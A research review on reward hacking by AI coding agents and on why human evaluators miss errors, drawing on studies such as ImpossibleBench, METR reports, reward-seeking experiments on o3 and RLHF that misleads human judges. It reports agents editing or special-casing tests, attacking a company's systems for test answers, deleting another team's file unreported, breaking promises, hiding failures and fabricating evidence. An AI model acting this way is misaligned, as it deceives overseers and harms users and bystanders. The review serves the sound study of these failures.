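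In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) counted cheating without having to judge each case. They altered the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might call for a function that returns 2 for a certain input, while the altered test accepts only 3. They prompted the agent to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it found a conflict, so an honest agent would score zero.

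On tasks based on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% when researchers had changed a single expected value in the tests and 54% when they had added a test that contradicted another. On short programming puzzles with one changed value, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the value needed to pass, or created objects that counted as equal to any value.

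The wording of the prompt mattered much more here than in METR's experiment, at least for the short puzzles. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt reduced its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent end the task by flagging it for a human brought the rate down to 9%, although this made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1. METR's instructions mostly just forbade cheating. The strict prompt and the flag also gave the agent something acceptable to do when it couldn't succeed honestly, which may be why they worked better.

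The cheating rates on impossible tasks don't carry over to ordinary work, because agents have no honest way to pass those tasks. But difficulty seems to encourage cheating on solvable tasks too. Rogero reports that Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that can use tools, found that reward hacking was widespread but varied between models. Some models that behaved well on the standard tasks cheated on harder variants. In 72% of reward-hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, and models often treated the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

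Later results in Rogero's review are no more reassuring. In its report on February and March 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode, often by trying to obtain the grading criteria. In June, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max to fix real bugs. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful fixes came from looking up a known solution. The same month, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and declined to treat the results as a robust measure of the model's ability. In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to a test.

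Coding agents also cheat outside tests. Transluce, a research organisation, searched transcripts of people working with coding agents for cases where the agent overstated its success or weakened the checks on its work. According to Rogero, nearly 2% of the transcripts contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. This is much lower than the headline benchmark rates, but it comes from real users' projects.

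Agents that work in teams can learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated before seeing a teammate's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The habit also carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

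The newest broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

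The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest. Rates also vary widely within one company. Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Google released within a week of each other. Current training methods therefore don't inevitably produce high rates. But a low average over 25 scenarios doesn't rule out high rates on other tasks, as METR's results for o3 suggested.

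### Whether more capable models cheat more

The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Zhong and colleagues generally found that they do, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cursor's study found the same general trend, except among OpenAI's GPT models. SpecBench, a 2026 benchmark of long coding tasks that Rogero also covers, found less reward hacking from more capable models.

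Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system without breaking set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time, and that cheating showed no clear trend with capability. The institute thinks the details of a model's training, including the training meant to make it behave well, have a large influence on cheating.

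That would explain much of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues trained small and large networks on the same flawed reward, so they could isolate the effect of size. Commercial models differ in their rewards and safety training as well as in capability. A more capable model can find exploits that a weaker one would miss, but its developer may also have done more to discourage it from using them. AISI points out that the danger can grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because stronger models may cheat in ways that are more harmful and harder to detect.

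### Learning to please the grader

A model that rarely cheats may have learned to do what its developers want, or it may expect graders to penalise cheating. These explanations are hard to tell apart as long as graders reward what developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on those beliefs.

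Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model might hack its reward by learning a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without any notion of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of o3 saved at four points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Some versions already reasoned openly about graders. In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

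Stating a grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable test, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise the setup. Højmark and colleagues instead trained the models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader prefers a feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, and that the developers prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is then

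grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the developers prefer f)

If a model uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The two preferences must conflict because, in early trials with only one preference, models inferred that other people wanted the same thing, so following the grader could have been an attempt to help the user.

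During the run, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, developers and a fictional European law. Its choices among those three changed comparatively little. The trend toward the grader was clear in the average over 14 coding evaluations but weak or uncertain on some of them.

In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task. One copy believed the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the reverse. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

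| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had seen any of the invented documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though its developers supposedly preferred a finished task. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

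Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. This training raised the average grader gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The method did less well on a model trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers think they had trained that model too weakly.

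The study shows that training for capability can make a model more responsive to its grader in particular. This can happen even if the grader judges every training example correctly, which would make it a case of goal misgeneralisation. The harm comes later, when the model is used with a grader that makes mistakes or with no grader. The versions of o3 in the study had no safety training, so the results don't establish that the version OpenAI released behaves the same way.

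### Recognising the behaviour as wrong

A developer who watches the boat circle in its lagoon can immediately see that it isn't racing, and no programmer would accept an edited test as a bug fix. Both are examples of reward misspecification because R is high and J is low. In the goblin case, OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and the fault became obvious only over many replies. Careful inspection therefore has to cover the policy's general behavior as well as individual outputs.

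Sakana's case shows that a cheat can be hard to find, even if it is easy to recognise once found. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results. Asking the models can't replace this review, because they didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. Evaluators could still reach the correct verdict in the cases they uncovered, given enough time and the right tools. It is less clear that evaluators could do so in another early example from Rogero's review, in which a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball and the person judging it believed the hand had grasped the ball.

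## Limits of human evaluation: definition, kinds and formal results

The person who judged the simulated robot hand saw only a two-dimensional image of a three-dimensional scene. Casper and colleagues explain that the hand learned to move into the viewer's line of sight instead of towards the object. Watching the clip for longer would not have helped, so the careful verdict J was high although the true value T was low.

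Human evaluation reaches its limits when J differs systematically from T. The error then persists when the same evaluators look again or when others with the same skills and tools replace them. It may disappear when the skills or tools change. A second camera to one side would have shown the gap between the hand and the ball, so this task was hard to supervise only for people with a single view.

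### Bias and noise

Raters' errors consist of noise, which differs from one rater to the next, and bias, which the raters share. Suppose n raters score the same output, and each score equals the true value plus a shared bias b plus independent noise with standard deviation s. The typical (root-mean-square) error of their average is

√(b² + s²/n)

With b = 2 and s = 3, a single rater is typically off by about 3.6 points. Averaging the scores of 100 raters cuts the noise from 3 to 0.3 but leaves the bias at 2, so the average is off by about 2.02. With 10,000 raters, the error would still be slightly above 2.

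Bias in the scores harms training if it favours some outputs over others, but not if it adds 2 to every score. Suppose a cautious, correct answer deserves a 6 and a confident, wrong answer deserves a 5, but raters score confident answers 2 points too high. With normally distributed noise, a single rater scores the wrong answer higher about 59% of the time. The average of 100 raters scores it higher about 99% of the time, so adding raters makes the wrong verdict look more certain.

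Agreement among raters is weak evidence that they are right because, as Casper and colleagues note, their mistakes can be correlated. For example, annotators who have to pick text that satisfies certain constraints may come to prefer evasive replies. Developers also tend to test the finished policy by the same human approval they used to train it, so a blind spot in training will probably reappear in the test.

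The form of the feedback can make matters worse. In an example from Casper and colleagues, option A is worth 1, and evaluators always recognise this. Option B is worth 10, but evaluators notice its value in only 40% of cases and otherwise think it is worth 0. If they gave scores, B would average 4. That is 6 points too low but still ahead of A. If they compare the two options, A wins 60% of the time, and a reward model fitted to those comparisons learns

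r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Training then steers the policy towards A and loses 9 points each time. A majority vote would not help, because if each rater independently notices or overlooks B's value, a majority of 101 raters prefers A about 98% of the time. Comparisons record which option looks better but not by how much. Scores record the size of the difference, but people find them harder to give, calibrate them poorly and are influenced by the order in which they see the examples.

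### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024, the alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, treat them as two ends of a spectrum. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, for instance about what a research paper implies.

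Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains one. Bowkis and colleagues at AISI also count writing among the fuzzy tasks that people can supervise. They reserve the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

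Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. The idea was widely accepted without supporting evidence, so asking more physicists in 1870 would have produced more votes for it. Physicists abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

Other writers use "fuzzy" more broadly. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a forum essay on measuring AI capabilities, calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because it is hard to check whether someone has achieved it. By that definition, recognising a bus is hardly fuzzy. The narrower usage is more helpful here because a task without written criteria may still have good evaluators.

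### Why a careful verdict can be wrong

The most ordinary limit on human evaluation is the time and money it takes. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that preparing an answer key or a set of test cases can make answers easy to check. But if the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous players confirms only some answers, and someone has to look up the rest. Money spent on reading long conversations could also buy more feedback on short ones, and Casper and colleagues expect this trade-off to make RLHF less effective in long conversations.

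Inspecting less thoroughly makes R less accurate but does not change J. The effort that inspection takes becomes a limit of evaluation only when even the most thorough inspection anyone can carry out is not enough, as might happen if an agent wrote more code in a month than a team could read in a year.

Evaluators may also lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users who rate a reply without seeing the web pages the model consulted. A reply that misreports a page may look exactly like an accurate one.

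An evaluator who can see everything relevant may still lack the competence to judge it. In *Aligned to whom?*, the software engineer Ryan Lopopolo (2026) complains that coding models write overly defensive error handling, and blames non-experts who rewarded it in training. Lopopolo presents no data on who rated the code, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. The essay also describes the position of most users. An expert programmer can see the faults in a model's code and has reason to suspect similar faults in its accounting or legal work, but lacks the expertise to find them.

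Experts can miss errors too, especially ones that people rarely make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that builds a test for hidden disloyalty in another AI system and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to that system that it is being tested. A human researcher would probably not make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

An output can also influence its own evaluation. Language models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which can win them better ratings. This bias can grow during training, because the policy learns which errors reviewers overlook. Suppose a policy makes 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 82 of the 100. If training then removes all the obvious errors, 10 errors remain, and reviewers catch one of them. The policy has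 improved, but the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 82% to 10%, so anyone who relies on the earlier rate will overestimate how many of the remaining errors reviewers catch.

Some outputs cannot be fully judged until long after they must be scored for training. Nobody can fully judge a retirement plan on the day an adviser writes it, although the client may know in 30 years whether it was good. A score given today has to be based on someone's opinion of the plan. Delay is less of a problem when the outcomes of similar past cases are known, since evaluators can learn from them which opinions to trust.

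In other cases the decisive test is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of AISI's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works but may kill the patient, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about its effect on people. Similarly, an AI system learning to make money could train on a virtual trading account, on a real one, or on the value of a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback at a higher risk, and a developer can stop while the risk is still tolerable.

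According to the note, research on aligning superintelligent AI probably has no such tolerable point. Testing the research directly would mean deploying the system and seeing whether it causes a catastrophe. The safe alternative is to have human evaluators judge the research, but they may be wrong. How serious this problem is depends largely on how much experiments on today's systems reveal about much more capable ones. If capabilities grow gradually, researchers may be able to correct their methods along the way.

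Bowkis and colleagues examine one such judgement, an overall assessment of how likely a new AI system is to be covertly pursuing a hidden objective. People may combine the studies behind the assessment badly even if each study is sound. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that the system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same assumption about how AI systems form their personalities, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten mislead could be 10%. Reviewers who can't see everything the papers have in common may give an estimate anywhere between these two figures.

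Finally, there may be no agreed standard to judge by. The forum discussion *my ai model delta compared to christiano* gives the example of someone who wants the fridge that best serves their long-term values. Even if an AI system supplied a mathematical proof that one fridge was best, the buyer could not check the proof, because they don't understand their own values well enough to tell whether its assumptions about those values are correct.

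The buyer has values that an answer could fit or fail to fit, but when users want different things, there may be no single T. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. Standard RLHF treats such disagreement as noise around one correct answer. If 60% of users want blunt advice and 40% want gentle advice, it learns to prefer blunt advice, and the other 40% get a policy that doesn't suit them.

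### The diamond in the vault

Another camera would have solved the problem with the robot hand, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that might defeat the extra cameras too. In this thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault is full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond from thieves. The owners can watch the room on camera but don't know how to operate the machinery against a skilled burglar, so they build an AI system to do it.

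The system considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly. The owners can follow some of these sequences, but many are far too complicated. One complicated sequence might keep the diamond safe on its pedestal. Another might let the diamond be taken and leave a fake in its place, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond.

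The two plans can produce identical videos, in which case the owners rate them equally. The system can choose the bad plan without any hostility toward the owners, because it searches for a plan that produces a good video, and fooling the camera may be easier than stopping a clever thief.

Christiano and colleagues agree that the owners should install many independent sensors and watch closely, but they are not satisfied with this approach because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every sensor. They also think it would be dangerous to depend on endlessly adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. The owners could instead avoid any AI system that chooses plans they cannot understand, but if such systems work much better than the alternatives, somebody will probably build one.

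Christiano and colleagues call their scenario a simplified caricature, and it provides no evidence about how often real systems would behave this way. It does isolate one kind of failure, in which the owners know exactly what they want and could easily understand the fact they need, but can't observe it. The AI system presumably has some internal representation of the tampering, since otherwise it could hardly predict what the camera would show. Several research proposals aim to extract that knowledge.

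### Feedback from a partial view

Lang and colleagues analyzed training when evaluators see only part of what happened. In their model, the policy has access to the full state of the world, while the evaluator sees only observations, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened in each run and uses it to estimate the run's value. The probability that the evaluator prefers one run to another depends on these estimates, through the same formula that reward models use. The training algorithm incorrectly treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything.

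Their main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. The user sees only the log. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so the difference lies in the failures. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user will lose time finding it, and skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log contains no message about the installation, the user thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped the step. The user therefore values the run at

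0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6

The hidden failure earns −0.6 and the visible one −5, so training teaches the agent to hide its failures. With these numbers, the user would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above 83% before the agent earned more by not hiding them. In simulations of a similar example, Lang and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour switched exactly where their theory predicted.

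The general result needs only a little algebra. For any policy, let J and T now be averages over all its runs. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates those runs and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underrates them. Then

J = T + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues assume that the same state always produces the same observation, that the algorithm has unlimited comparisons, and that the trained policy gets the highest possible J. Suppose the trained policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not get the highest J. The trained policy then has a higher J and a lower T than the best policy, so its E⁺ − E⁻, which equals J − T, must be larger. For instance, if the best policy has a T of 8 and a J of 7, and the trained policy has a T of 6 and a J of 9, then E⁺ − E⁻ is −1 for the best policy and 3 for the trained one.

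It can rise in two ways. If E⁺ goes up, the policy exhibits what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, as when the agent hides errors. If E⁻ goes down, the policy exhibits overjustification, meaning it sacrifices true value to make its good work visible. A policy can do both. In their example of overjustification, a user suspects that a silent log means the agent skipped a step, so the agent prints a long report that the user would rather not read. Similarly, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

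An agent can be "deceptive" in this sense without intending to deceive, as long as training raises the score by making the evaluator's beliefs less accurate. The theorem also does not imply that a partial view always leads to a bad policy. If an evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, J would equal T even if they saw nothing, because they could calculate the policy's average performance. Lang and colleagues regard this case as unrealistic, but it shows that the harm depends on what evaluators believe about the policy as well as on what they can see.

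A designer who knew those beliefs could try to correct for them. A second theorem gives the limit of this approach. Let G assign each possible run its true value. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, the designer can learn only that the true values belong to the family

G + G′ + c

where c is any constant. G′ is any assignment of values that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero, under the evaluator's beliefs, for every possible observation. Adding G′ changes the values of runs but not the evaluator's estimates, so the feedback stays the same.

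Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 with error messages switched on and 4 with them suppressed, and the user, who can't tell which happened, thinks the two equally likely. The feedback reveals only the average, 5. Values of 0 with messages on and 10 with them suppressed would give the same average, and a designer who adopted those values would train the agent to suppress error messages. In the example with the long report, by contrast, the only possible G′ is zero, so the feedback determines everything except the constant.

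Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four small simulated cases in which ordinary RLHF had failed to learn the best policy. It succeeded in three, though they attribute one success to luck because the feedback still left the values ambiguous. They also prove that without such ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Applying the correction to people would still be difficult, because real evaluators don't hold precise beliefs about everything that might have happened on a computer and don't choose as the formula assumes.

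### Separating values from errors

A designer might hope to learn the evaluators' beliefs and biases by watching what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot provide this. They make the task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and how the environment works. The observer has to explain that policy by two things, a reward function R that represents the person's values and a planner p that turns values into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if

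p(R) = π

Any reward function R is compatible with an observed policy π, since a planner could ignore R and produce π regardless. For example, several explanations fit the moves of a chess player who keeps losing. The natural one is that the player wants to win and makes mistakes. The player could also be flawless and want to make exactly those moves, or act from habit and want nothing, or want to lose but have a planner that systematically works against that aim. These explanations all predict the same games, so watching more games can't show which is correct.

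Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, does not resolve this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to generate π. The flawless-player and creature-of-habit explanations contain little more than that, because a few extra lines of code turn π into either one, so both are among the simplest available. Reversing the sign of both the values and the planner also takes little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

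These results assume a reasonable programming language, one in which such basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a formal proof, that the explanation people would accept is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

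Ratings are behaviour too, and a consistent preference for confident answers fits both a rater who values confidence and one who mistakes it for accuracy. The first rater's preference belongs in T, while the second's is an error in J. Asking the rater may help in practice, but a designer would have to decide how far to trust the reply. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

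People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions about what others usually want and what counts as roughly rational. Most onlookers assume, for example, that a chess player wants to win. The theorem does not rule out a machine learning a person's values from behaviour and a few such assumptions, though Armstrong and Mindermann do not establish how few would be enough. Even marking a rater's choices against an answer key requires such an assumption. The key can show that the rater preferred a false answer, but this is an error only if the rater wanted a true one.

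## Evidence that human evaluators miss errors and that training exploits it

When people misjudge a system's work, training does not necessarily make the problem worse. Random mistakes mostly add noise and leave the policy nothing to exploit. To show that people miss errors, researchers need outputs whose quality is known independently of the evaluators' judgments. To show that training exploits these oversights, they also need to compare outputs from before and after training, judged by the same kind of evaluator.

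### Errors that people miss

Early evidence came from much weaker models than today's. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people look for flaws in summaries. The evaluators missed over half of the critical errors, even though they had no time limit and could check each summary against the original passage. The study was mainly about model-written critiques, which helped people notice more flaws.

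*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. This is weaker evidence about evaluation because the participants were asked to write programs, not to audit the assistant's suggestions, but their task was closer to how most people use these tools.

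### Experts judging research proposals

Evaluators can point to a security flaw or a false statement in a summary. Research proposals are harder to judge because nobody knows in advance how a project will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. It also shows how much experienced researchers disagree with one another.

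Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals of 200 to 250 words, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. Four researchers judged each set of three proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To check a preference, Baig and colleagues compared it with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

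| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Random choice would give 50%. Discussion did not improve agreement overall. It helped only when researchers ended up strongly confident, which happened in less than a fifth of the comparisons. The 83% figure comes from only 18 pairs of proposals.

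For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident preferences with a gap of at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, mostly of proposals for different questions. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. Excluding ties, these scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time, which is the benchmark's estimate of human performance.

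The figure measures agreement, and turning it into accuracy takes further assumptions. Suppose that each pair has a better proposal, that every researcher picks it with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

On these assumptions, 77% agreement gives a p, the chance that a label is correct, of about 87%, and the original 53% gives only about 62%. At 87%, about one label in eight is wrong, and a perfect judge of research would score about 87% on the benchmark. The labels could be more accurate than this, because the researchers who supplied them were confident and those used for comparison often weren't. They could also be much less accurate if the researchers share a bias, such as undervaluing a certain kind of project.

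The labels also come mostly from two researchers, who supplied 38 and 27 of the 92. On 16 pairs, most of the comparisons with other researchers' scores favoured the proposal labelled worse.

Recordings of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time would fix many of these cases. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the participants had enough resources to form a considered opinion, and they had only about six minutes per proposal before discussion. But rereading the proposal would not settle the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, or a further 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

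The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. The models' ranking also changed with the prompt. The main test asked models to predict a particular researcher's preferences. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgement instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

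Newer models did not reliably score higher. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, matched 56% of the labels, and Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, matched 51%. Seven models scored below 50%, the lowest being Gemini 3.1 Pro at 41%, although guessing could easily produce these scores. Random mistakes in the labels would pull every model's score towards 50% but could not push it below 50% on average. A score reliably below 50% would mean that the model tends to disagree with the researchers, and the benchmark can't show whose judgement is better.

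Models do much better when experimental results determine the score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Both chose which experiments to run and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the best expert attempts. The study estimates that it got as much out of its experiments as an expert would with 2.3 times the computing power (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). Choosing experiments for a fixed problem is a different skill from judging which problem is worth working on, and Baig and colleagues did not test Opus 5.5. Low scores on TASTE are therefore weak evidence that models lack research judgement in general.

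### Training on flawed verdicts

None of this shows that training makes evaluation harder. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that claim directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two 7-billion-parameter language models. They wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF would make wrong answers more convincing even when no one was trying to make the models deceptive.

One model answered questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct choice. The other model wrote Python programs for APPS, a collection of algorithm problems with about 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed them all.

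For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained one on verdicts that people gave, without time limits, on similar answers and arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the coding task, so they imitated how people checked programs. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This crude reward correlated with human verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

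The researchers then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question answering, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF. For each task, they judged outputs on 250 questions.

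| Task and reward | Rise in approval | All verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so evaluators judged wrong answers to the same questions both times.

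The figures from before RLHF support the claim that evaluators miss errors, since they already misjudged between 31% and 43% of outputs. The increases after RLHF support the claim that training exploits this. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than random guessing. Approval rose by only 6 points while the error rate rose by 15.6, so if correctness stayed level, evaluators must have rejected more of the correct answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

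Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The programming evaluators worked at least as hard after RLHF, spending 558 seconds on each program compared with 540 before, and writing slightly more tests. The result also did not come from a few gullible people, since error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reading evaluators under the two reward models and for 90% of the programming evaluators. The statistical evidence for the programming evaluators is weaker (p = 0.049) because there were only ten of them.

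In the most informative check, the models trained on the correct answers and the full test suites instead. Their correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the flawed rewards. The damage therefore came mainly from rewarding outputs that looked right, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

The evaluators' comments suggest how the models persuaded them. Before RLHF, the reading model often made its errors obvious, for example by starting to defend one answer and ending with the other. After RLHF, it argued consistently for the wrong answer, picked out passages that seemed to support it, or invented more convincing evidence. In a question about open-access publishing, it supported a wrong answer with statistics that Wen and colleagues identify as fabricated, and the evaluator agreed with the answer because of those statistics.

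The programs changed in a similar way. They contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the tests in the full suite but failed the first test the evaluator tried. After RLHF, the program passed only 26.8% of the suite, even though it passed all of the evaluator's tests.

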